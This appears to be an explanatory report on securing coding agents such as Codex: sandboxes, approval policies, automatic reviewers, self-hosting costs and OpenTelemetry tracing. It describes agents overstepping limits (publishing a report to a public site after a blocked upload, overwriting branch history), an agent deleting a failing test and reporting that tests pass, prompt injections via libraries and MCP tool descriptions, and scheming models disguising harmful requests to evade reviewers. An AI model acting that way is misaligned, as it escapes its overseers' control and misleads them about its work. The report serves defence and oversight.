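Codex can run as a program on a developer's computer. OpenAI (2026) describes in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* how it controls the agent on its own staff's machines. The controls work together:

| Control | What it determines | How OpenAI sets it for its staff |
|---|---|---|
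| Sandbox mode | Which files commands can change and whether they can use the network | Reading only, or writing within set directories |
| Approval policy | When Codex must ask before it acts | It asks when an action would leave the sandbox |
| Reviewer | Who answers the request | A second agent, called Auto-review |
| Network rules | Which hosts commands can reach | Allows expected hosts, blocks some, asks about unfamiliar ones |
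| Command rules | Which commands can run outside the sandbox without approval | Allows viewing pull requests and reading logs from servers |
| Managed requirements | Which settings employees cannot override | Forbids running without the sandbox |

The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the model can't exempt a command from it on its own. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands Codex runs can by default change files in the project's directory and in temporary directories, but they have no network access. The `.git` directory, where git keeps the project's history, is read-only, as are the directories that hold Codex's configuration.

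Some of the settings are easy to get wrong. Turning on network access for commands lets them reach any host unless the proxy that applies the network rules is also on. Turning on the proxy alone does nothing, because the network is still off. A build may also fail to reach a company's internal package registry even after the company adds it to the allowlist, because Codex blocks any host name that resolves to a private address. The administrator then has to either allow that exact address or allow private addresses generally, and allowing them generally gives the agent access to much more of the internal network.

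Command rules match the start of a command. OpenAI allows `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request, and `kubectl logs`, which reads a running service's logs. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` would let the agent write any Python program and run it outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore recommends precise rules, such as one that allows only `cargo test`.

The main weakness of agents on laptops is that the employee controls both the agent and its limits. Managed requirements address this, and they apply whether the employee uses the desktop app, the command line or an editor. An administrator can distribute them from the cloud or install them on the machine. OpenAI also ties each login to the company's workspace, and Codex can export its logs to a central system.

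The requirements cover only Codex. An employee might also install a personal agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and give it the same files and passwords. To control such agents, the company has to restrict which programs its computers can run or which hosts they can reach.

A company may also need different requirements for different machines. Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, because the container can block operating-system features that the sandbox uses. In that case, OpenAI advises customers to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex in its full-access mode. OpenAI's requirement for its own staff would forbid that mode, so a company that applied the same requirement to both laptops and container-based build servers could find that the agent doesn't run on the servers.

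### Three requests from the build agent

Suppose a developer asks Codex to find out why the build fails, fix it and push the fix to a new branch. The company allows access to its git host and package registry, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and sends approval requests to the automatic reviewer.

Codex first issues the build command, which reads files in the project directory, writes its output there and downloads libraries from the registry. The sandbox allows all of this, so the command runs without approval. The model later edits the source file that caused the error, which also requires no approval.

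The agent then tries to commit the change and push it. A commit writes to `.git`, which is read-only inside the sandbox, so Codex has to ask to run the command outside it. Without automatic review, the developer would see a prompt and could approve the command once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Here Codex sends the planned command and the recent context to a second agent, which assesses how risky the command is and whether the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need clear enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. The developer asked for a push to a new branch, so this request should pass, but that instruction wouldn't cover overwriting the main branch. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the command doesn't run.

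Later the agent tries to upload the full build log to pastebin.com, perhaps because of instructions in a malicious library, or to share it with a colleague. The network rules block the upload. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it, so a broad permission elsewhere in the configuration wouldn't let the upload through.

The second explanation is realistic. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped it. The pastebin rule wouldn't have covered that site. Requests to unfamiliar hosts go to a reviewer for approval, so the outcome would have depended on the reviewer's judgement.

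### How people answer approval requests

Control over approvals is less useful if people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max* (2026). Those rates don't by themselves prove carelessness, because a careful person should approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 are harmless.

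A controlled study gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

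The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, but it explains only part of the failure, because the testers missed about 83% even when they were fresh. On these figures, if a company cut the number of prompts to a handful, its reviewers would still approve most of the dangerous commands they saw.

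The study probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers worked in a test environment and had none of their own systems at risk, although they knew they were being evaluated. An engineer responsible for a production database may read more closely. Anthropic also sells the classifier that performed best in the comparison. Still, the engineer would have to do several times better than the testers to be a reliable safeguard.

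Adding human review to the classifier would also have helped little. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users also find ways to stop the prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports that a sizable minority of their colleagues allowed every command starting with `python`. One colleague's configuration always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

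People do seem to pay attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they dislike its design, not because it is dangerous, so the figure doesn't measure safety. But it suggests that a person's attention is better used on a whole change than on forty separate commands. For the build agent, the natural place for that check is the pull request, where a colleague can read the finished fix before it reaches the main branch. OpenAI likewise recommends reviewing the agent's changes like any other pull request.

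Pull request review comes too late to stop a command that leaks a password or deletes a database. To prevent that, the company needs limits that work even when nobody is paying attention, such as a read-only directory, a blocked host or a token that works for only one repository. Running the harness lets the company set many of these limits itself, which is a better reason to run it than being able to ask employees for permission.

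### Letting a model answer instead

OpenAI and Anthropic now use models to answer most approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user for approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven denied cases, which left three interruptions instead of 720. The proportions depend on the work and on how tightly the company restricts the sandbox.

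The reviewer approves 99% of requests, a rate that would look bad in a person, so it matters what it denies. On artificial test cases, it stopped 90.3% of agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included other attacks, such as deleting or altering data. They attribute most of the additional misses to actions that weren't serious enough to deny.

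An outside test produced a weaker result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's full-access mode, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded (about 137 of 720), compared with 5.83% (42) under Auto-review. The reviewer and the sandbox together therefore removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks, which is useful but far from 99.3%. The difference may be partly because Auto-review sees only actions that already need approval, so it never sees an attack that stays within the permitted limits. OpenAI also released a new version of the reviewer soon after the test.

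None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models tested with Anthropic's classifier. This is only weak evidence that the classifier works, since an average of just 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without any permission checks. Most of the difference between the two companies' results probably comes from the models.

Anthropic's classifier sometimes misses agents that go too far while trying to help. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases from inside the company, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier usually detected the danger but gave too much weight to something the user had said. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for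 someone who carefully checks every action. The later study suggests that few people are so careful, but Anthropic still recommends that users review major changes to production systems themselves.

Automatic review also did better in real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

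Automatic review also gives the provider a role again in a decision that the company had taken over. When OpenAI introduced Auto-review, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4, so the company's harness had to send requests to OpenAI's servers for a decision. The company can write part of the reviewer's policy and prevent employees from changing it, but it can't guarantee how the model will apply that policy. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine.

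### What it costs to run

A company that hosts the service has to secure the server, the database and the sandboxes, install updates and watch for unusual use. Anthropic does most of this work for customers of the hosted version. Self-hosting may also come with a deadline. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that customers have eight hours to act if a safety risk is flagged in the software. Owen worked only from the headline, which doesn't define a safety risk or specify whether acting means installing an update or shutting the agents down. If the deadline is as strict as it sounds, a company will need staff available outside office hours, since 64 hours pass between five o'clock on Friday and nine o'clock on Monday. A company should check the contract before planning its staffing.

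Updates can also drop support for systems that a company still uses. Version 0.115 of Codex switched to a different Linux sandbox and so ended support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. A company with older Windows machines then had to either upgrade them or stay on an old version of Codex.

Some companies have given up running their own agents. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) describes how Every ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines. Its small team had to monitor them constantly, repair crashes and log in again when tokens expired. Every replaced these agents with a single shared one on Anthropic's hosted service. This is one company's experience, and Every changed both the agent's design and its host, so some of the improvement may come from having one agent to maintain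 instead of dozens. A company with experienced server administrators might have had less trouble, but it would still have had to do the monitoring and repairs.

The risk of a stale harness is greatest for a company that writes its own. With OpenAI's library or Anthropic's self-hosted server, the company mostly has to install new versions, but some features may still reach the hosted services first. When OpenAI updated the library in April, it was still working on letting the model combine tool calls in code, a feature its hosted service had at launch in September.

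Anthropic hasn't published a price for the self-hosted software, but staff costs are easier to estimate. An engineer who costs $100 an hour and spends one eight-hour day a month on the server costs $800 a month, enough to pay for about 3,600 hours of Amazon's hosting at 22 cents an hour. A company with a few agents is therefore unlikely to save money by running the harness itself, so its reason for doing so would have to be a desire for control or a contract that requires it.

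## The case for running the model in-house as well

A company that runs its own harness still sends its prompts and the files its agent reads to whoever serves the model. Some defence, government, health and financial bodies can't accept this because of secrecy rules, data-protection law or a policy against depending on foreign suppliers. If they run the model too, the agent can repair the build without sending any model requests outside the organisation.

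Organisations usually run a model in-house for secrecy, but continuity is another reason. On 10 September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would answer all requests for its V4 Pro model with the newer V4.1 Flash. Customers who had tested their agents on V4 Pro had four days to test them on its replacement. An organisation with its own copy of V4 Pro's published weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

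### Who wants this

The British government is paying for an in-house model service and a harness to go with it. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £2 million contract under which Doubleword will give government access to open-weight models on "UK sovereign infrastructure". A second contract, worth £3.1 million, pays the defence company Arondite for a harness that will let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. The government announced both on 2 December, so they are still plans.

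*Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives instructions for running an open-weight Chinese model on the centre's own eight-GPU server.

Advocates of digital sovereignty make a broader argument about ownership. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a Māori-language broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. No commercial provider would have built these models, because the language has almost no market. This is a good argument for communities that commercial providers don't serve, but a weaker one for a company that wants its build to stay fixed, since several providers would sell it that service.

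Evidence from banks and hospitals is weaker. Cirrascale lists financial services and healthcare among the industries that have had to choose between control of their data and the best models, but it sells on-premises AI and hopes to win customers in those industries.

Defence bodies don't keep everything in-house either. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that the US Defense Department was adding ChatGPT to its internal platform for sensitive but unclassified work. Other organisations could also sort their work by sensitivity and use the in-house model only for the part that needs it.

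### What it takes

The organisation first needs a model whose weights it can download. The strongest in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The organisation needs to check the licence before it buys hardware. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

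The weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the model's calculations. Kimi K3, which preceded K3.1 Pro and has the same number of parameters, stores most of them in about four bits each. Storing all of them in exactly four bits would take 1,400 GB, but the files take up 1,561 GB. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, calculates that a server with eight Nvidia B300s has 2,304 GB, enough to hold the model with 743 GB to spare. Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little.

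The spare memory holds the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token in its context, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. An agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and with several agents running at once, one server may not be enough. *Kimi K3*, the deployment guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, gives eight GB300s as the minimum and recommends several machines for production traffic.

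Older GPUs can work if there are enough of them. Hyperstack, another GPU rental company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which aren't on the official list of supported hardware. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the containers started, and it could call two tools in one turn.

Gates (2026), in *Running on-premise in an agentic world*, argues that on-premises AI is "costly, slow, and quickly outdated". The weights are easy to replace when a better model comes out, but the hardware may not have enough memory for the new one. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists eight H200s, or about 640 GB of memory, as enough to run Kimi K2.6. An organisation that bought such a server could not have loaded the later Kimi K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters.

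Serving software, such as vLLM, loads the weights and answers requests over the network. vLLM uses the same interface as OpenAI, so the main change to a harness that already works with OpenAI's models is the address it sends requests to. The standard commands for Kimi K3 include `--trust-remote-code`, which lets the server run code that comes with the model. Security staff should read that code before allowing it on a machine that will process the company's private repository.

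The harness has to suit the model too. Kimi K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a format its parser doesn't support, and vLLM's guide suggests checking each call against the tool's definition and asking the model again if it doesn't match. A harness without that check might treat the garbled call as a final message and stop halfway through the repair. The guide also says developers should keep the model's earlier reasoning and tool calls in the history. DeepSeek lists OpenCode as fully supporting V4.1 Flash, but OpenCode has no runtime sandbox, so the company would have to add one.

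Some setup mistakes are hard to notice. On AMD's accelerators, one setting used by itself can make two parts of the software use different layouts for the weights. This corrupts the output without producing an error, so an agent on that server would just seem less capable.

### A data centre, an isolated network or a laptop

When the model runs in the organisation's own data centre, it is another internal service. The build agent can still reach the git host and the package registry, and administrators can download new models and software updates. The agent may also still reach the internet through its tools, because moving the model in-house does not restrict what the sandbox can contact.

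An air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside, does impose that limit, but it makes the rest of the job harder. The build downloads libraries, so the organisation needs a complete copy of them inside the network, and someone has to carry in each update. The agent also can't look up the documentation for an unfamiliar library, which probably makes it more likely to invent a function that doesn't exist. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a conference talk on moving an AI service into production on an isolated defence network, lists such hallucinations among the risks, along with the limits of local models and the difficulty of calling tools offline. It also stresses the need for human oversight.

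Several companies now sell packages for isolated networks. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that Palantir's package lets US agencies train Nvidia's open models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Launches Missionforce Foundry for Secure Government AI* describes a similar product for building agents, announced on 1 December 2026.

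The third option is a model on the user's own device. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. Diagnosing a leaf takes one step, but an agent has to choose the right next step many times in a row, and small models are worse at that. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are far too large for a laptop's memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. A laptop agent can therefore be useful for small repairs, but the company would give up perhaps a year of progress.

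### Closed models on the customer's premises

Organisations that want to run a closed model on their own premises can use Google's Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google had made it generally available for air-gapped installations in August 2025 and that a version for connected data centres was in preview. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean government bodies among the early adopters, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies.

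The customer gets a managed product rather than a file of weights. Shirodkar, the Google vice-president in charge of Google Distributed Cloud, describes it as "fully managed" and says it can range from one server to hundreds of racks. Gemini runs on Nvidia Blackwell systems, which customers can buy through Google or another supplier. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* also provide for resellers.

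Cirrascale sells Gemini in a smaller form, on a single server. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell-made machine with eight Nvidia GPUs and confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory while a program is using it. The model is erased from the machine when the power is cut. This design protects the customer's data, and it probably also stops the customer from copying Google's weights.

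Mistral, a French developer that has kept some of its models' weights private, offers another way to run a model in-house. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Goes Air-Gapped via Cloudera Mistral Deal*, reports that the data company Cloudera is adding Mistral's full range to its platform, with support for air-gapped use. Anthropic's self-hosted agent service, by contrast, still calls Claude remotely.

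### How far behind open-weight models are

The size of the gap depends a lot on the task. On 27 October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, including several in which an agent must complete a job. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released a week later, was the best open-weight model with 46. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, gives further results from the model's launch.

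| Test | What the agent has to do | Leading closed model | Best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change a real repository well enough that its maintainer would accept the change | 46% | 28% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research in a terminal | 63% | 34% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a terminal | 66.4% | 65.7% | *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* |
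| ProgramBench | Rebuild an entire program | 65.0% | 31.5% | *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* |

FrontierCode is the closest of these benchmarks to the build repair, because a fix that passes the tests is of little use if the team won't merge it. The 28% score on FrontierCode is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's, and the other three scores are Kimi K3.1 Pro's. An organisation that can run only one of the two models may therefore see a wider gap on some of its work than the table shows.

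The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis updated its index. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version's weight. Developers of open-weight models may have tuned them for the public tests, which would have made them look better than they were. But the firm also added harder scientific work, so the wider gap doesn't prove that they did.

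The lag seems more modest when measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a separate Artificial Analysis index whose scale stays the same over the years. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a government that rules out Chinese models roughly doubles its lag.

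Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and in October it estimated the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow cyber tasks and seven on longer exercises. In April, CAISI, its American counterpart, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

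AISI's result suggests that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. Mozilla's analysis is consistent with this. It found that both kinds of model can do tasks of under eight hours, but that closed models pull ahead on tasks of eight to twelve hours. A forty-minute build repair is well under eight hours, so an open-weight model will probably get the build to pass in most cases where a closed one would, though reviewers may send back more of its fixes.

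Kimi K3.1 Pro also ranks near the top, but not first, in results from real use. Agent Arena ranks models by signs of success or failure in people's actual sessions with agents, such as complaints, corrections and failed shell commands. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its score for running shell commands reliably rose from 4.5% below the average model to 7.9% above it in one release.

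### When it saves money

A model in-house costs about the same whether its agents are busy or idle, while a provider charges by the token. The two cost the same at a monthly volume of

*T* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

where *F* is the fixed monthly cost, *p* is the provider's average price per token, and *c* is what each extra token costs the organisation to process itself.

Renting 32 H100s from Hyperstack costs $64 an hour, or $46,720 for a 730-hour month. Adding 40 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour brings *F* to $50,720. If the rent covers electricity, *c* is close to zero until the servers are full. A company that owned its servers would spread the purchase price over their useful life, include each month's share in *F*, and include the cost of the extra electricity in *c*.

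The provider's average price depends on how the agent works. Suppose a long repair takes a hundred passes, in which the harness sends ten million tokens, only 200,000 of them new, and the model writes 50,000. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the repair would cost $20.50 at full price. But providers usually charge much less for repeated input. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists prices of $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, with a 98% discount on cached input.

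| Model and pricing | Fixed monthly cost | Provider's price per repair | Average price per million tokens | Break-even tokens per month | Break-even repairs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, no discount | $50,720 | $20.50 | $2.04 | 25 billion | 2,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, assuming a 90% discount on repeated input | $50,720 | $2.86 | $0.28 | 178 billion | 17,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 98% discount | $15,680 | $0.18 | $0.018 | 880 billion | 88,000 |

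The DeepSeek row uses the company's peak prices and assumes that this smaller model, with 552 billion parameters, fits on eight H100s at the same hourly rate. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026), off-peak prices are half as high, which would double the break-even volume for repairs run in those hours.

Even the middle row requires about 590 long repairs a day, and few companies break that many builds. The servers would also have to generate about 340 tokens a second around the clock, although builds tend to fail in bursts during working hours. A company with thousands of agents on other work might reach that volume. For most others, renting the same open-weight model by the token is far cheaper.

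A company choosing on quality would compare its own server with a closed model instead. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $10.04 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, the $50,720 cluster breaks even with Opus at about 5,100 tasks a month and with Sol at about 39,900. GPT-6.1 Sol also scored 55 on the index to Kimi's 46, so at moderate volumes it is both cheaper and better. This comparison doesn't apply to an organisation with a classified network, because it has no provider's price to compare with.

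### What the operator can see, and what nobody else is watching

An organisation that serves an open-weight model can record everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Providers of closed models may pass on only a summary of the reasoning. vLLM separates Kimi K3's reasoning from its answers and tool calls, so the harness can store each in the session log. If the build agent deletes a failing test, a colleague can read what the model wrote just before.

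The operator can also record the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers each layer computes as the model processes and generates text. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to detect, for example, whether a model is treating a passage as an instruction. In principle, a probe could flag a prompt injection that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. But the usual serving interface returns only text, so the organisation needs extra software to record the numbers and people with research skills to build and test the probes. Few companies that only want an agent to fix their builds will have them. A customer running a closed model such as Gemini on its own premises is unlikely to get this access.

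Access to the weights doesn't reveal how the model was trained. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

But an organisation that runs the model in-house loses the provider's filters and the staff who watch for misuse. If someone uses a stolen account to write malware, a provider might notice, but on an in-house server only the organisation can. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyber exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. It also warned that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

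Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a later version, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An employee with access to a company's own copy of the model could attempt the same thing without anyone outside the company seeing the requests.

Moonshot tried to build some protection into the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity material from part of the training data and from the reinforcement learning tasks. The model's score on Moonshot's own exploit test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so most of the ability remains.

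Losing the provider's filters can also help with legitimate work, because no outside classifier can misclassify a repair as malware and block it. The company can write its own rules for what to block and use a second in-house model to review the agent's actions without sending them to a provider. The reviewer also needs accelerator memory, and the company should test whether it catches planted prompt injections before relying on it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, so the choice of model can also affect how well the agent resists attacks.

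## How an agent's observations, reasoning and actions are recorded

The morning after the build agent pushes its fix, a colleague notices that one of the project's tests is missing. The agent might have deleted it to get the build to pass, or the test might have covered a feature the company dropped months ago. The colleague needs a record of the run to find out, and the records many agents produce by default wouldn't be enough.

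### What a complete record holds

| Part of the record | Contents | Example from the build repair |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Files, command output, page text, screenshots | The build's error message and the test that failed |
| Reasoning | Written reasoning, plans, summaries of earlier steps | A note that the test looks out of date |
| Actions | Tool calls with their exact arguments | The command that deletes the test |
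| Approvals | The rule, model or person that allowed an action | The automatic reviewer's decision to allow the push |
| Effects | Results, and changes to files and other systems | The deleted file and the new commit |

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list for a framework that grades agents from their records alone. The framework also keeps the user's original request next to the prompt the model received, because a difference between the two can mean that somebody slipped in an instruction.

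The record should include a copy of what the agent observed. A web address isn't enough, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. Screenshots should be saved at the size the model received, because a harness may shrink them until small text becomes unreadable.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action the model proposed separately from the action that actually ran. The two can differ for innocent reasons, such as when the harness adds a time limit to a command or a person edits the command before approving it. It also records the observable outcome instead of the agent's description of it. If an agent deletes the failing test and then reports that all tests pass, the report is true but omits the deletion.

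### The session log and the context

When a run is short, the context of the last model call contains nearly everything in the session log, but in a long run the harness has summarised or removed much of that material from the context. A reviewer who has only the log may therefore blame the wrong component for a failure.

Suppose the repository's contribution guide forbids deleting tests without the test team's consent. The agent reads the guide on its fifth pass through the loop. On the sixtieth, the harness summarises the earlier passes and leaves out the rule. On the eightieth, the agent deletes a test. From the log, it looks as if the model read the rule and then broke it. But the context of the eightieth call shows that the model no longer had the rule. The company should fix how its harness writes summaries, and a different model might well have made the same mistake.

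Truncated output causes similar confusion. A failed build might print 5,000 lines, with the cause of the failure on line 40, and the harness might pass only the last 200 lines to the model. If the log keeps the full output, the model will seem to have overlooked a line it never received.

Storing the whole context of every call solves this but takes a lot of space. In the run of a hundred passes described earlier, the harness sent about ten million tokens, of which 200,000 were distinct. At roughly four bytes per token, the full contexts take 40 MB and the distinct material takes 0.8 MB. A harness can instead store each item once and keep, for every call, an ordered list of references to the items it sent. With two new items per pass and 32 bytes per reference, the lists add about 0.3 MB. The harness must also store the summaries as items, since they exist nowhere else.

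This works only if the company can read the summaries. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server can shorten the history in Codex and return part of the result as an encrypted block. The company then has the replacement for the old history but can't tell what the model retained.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI name the steps of an agent's run and the facts to record about each one, so a company can read records from different agents in the same tool. The record of one run is a trace, made up of timed steps called spans. Every span except the first has a parent span.

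OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual structure of a trace, with one span for the agent at the top and spans for model and tool calls beneath it.

| Step | Span name | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking the agent | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Calling the model | `chat` and the model's name | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
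| Executing a tool | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `error.type` if the call failed |

According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the agent span's kind should be `CLIENT` for an agent that runs as a remote service and can be `INTERNAL` for one that runs inside the calling program. `CLIENT` doesn't show who owns the machine the agent runs on, because a harness on the company's own server is also remote from the program that calls it.

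Of the two attributes for the model's name, the first holds the model that the harness requested and the second holds the model that answered. When Anthropic's self-hosted server sends a declined request to a weaker Claude model, the names should differ. A simple search would then find every such call, as long as the software fills in the second attribute with the model that answered.

Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the model's instructions, its input and output messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all opt-in, so they are not recorded by default. According to the specification, this material is often large and sensitive, and a company may want to give fewer people access to it than to ordinary operational data.

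A developer who needs the content can attach it to the spans or store it elsewhere and put references on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of data. The specification still lists a common format for those references as "TODO", so one tool may not be able to follow references written by another. It also advises against recording tool definitions by default, because they are large. A company that connects its agent to outside MCP servers may want to record them anyway, since a malicious server could put an instruction to the model in a tool's description.

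The choice applies to every arrangement, because hosted agents can now produce traces too. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that in October Anthropic began a public beta for exporting OpenTelemetry traces from its model interface, managed agents and developer libraries. So a company that lets Anthropic run the harness can still collect a record on its own systems, though Anthropic's software writes it.

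### Whether the conventions are stable

Published accounts of OpenTelemetry's conventions conflict. Business Tech Navigator describes them as a release with concrete attributes, including `gen_ai.tool.status`, which isn't in OpenTelemetry's own list. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, says some parts of the conventions are more stable than others.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has the status "Development", and so does every attribute beginning with `gen_ai` in the tables for model calls, agents and tools. The tables label `error.type`, `server.address` and `server.port` as stable, but these come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions, which apply to any kind of software. Those labels may have led some readers to think that part of the AI conventions was finished.

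Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. This has probably added to the confusion, because the old definitions now look deprecated when they have only moved. Wang also found that the new repository was marked as in development and had no official release as of 21 August. Many companies use the conventions, but the names could still change.

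OpenTelemetry's names for recorded facts change between versions. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, lists changes in each of five successive versions. One replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a saved search for the old name misses records that use the new one. Existing recording software is supposed to keep using its old version until someone sets an option to switch, so two agents in the same company can both follow OpenTelemetry correctly and still label the same fact differently.

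A company can protect itself by noting which version each agent uses and testing the output after every update. OpenTelemetry's Weaver program can help with this testing by comparing records with the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents write the recording code for other AI frameworks, Weaver checks what the code produces, and engineers review the result. The project tried this because adding support for each new framework takes engineers a lot of time.

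### A trace of the build repair

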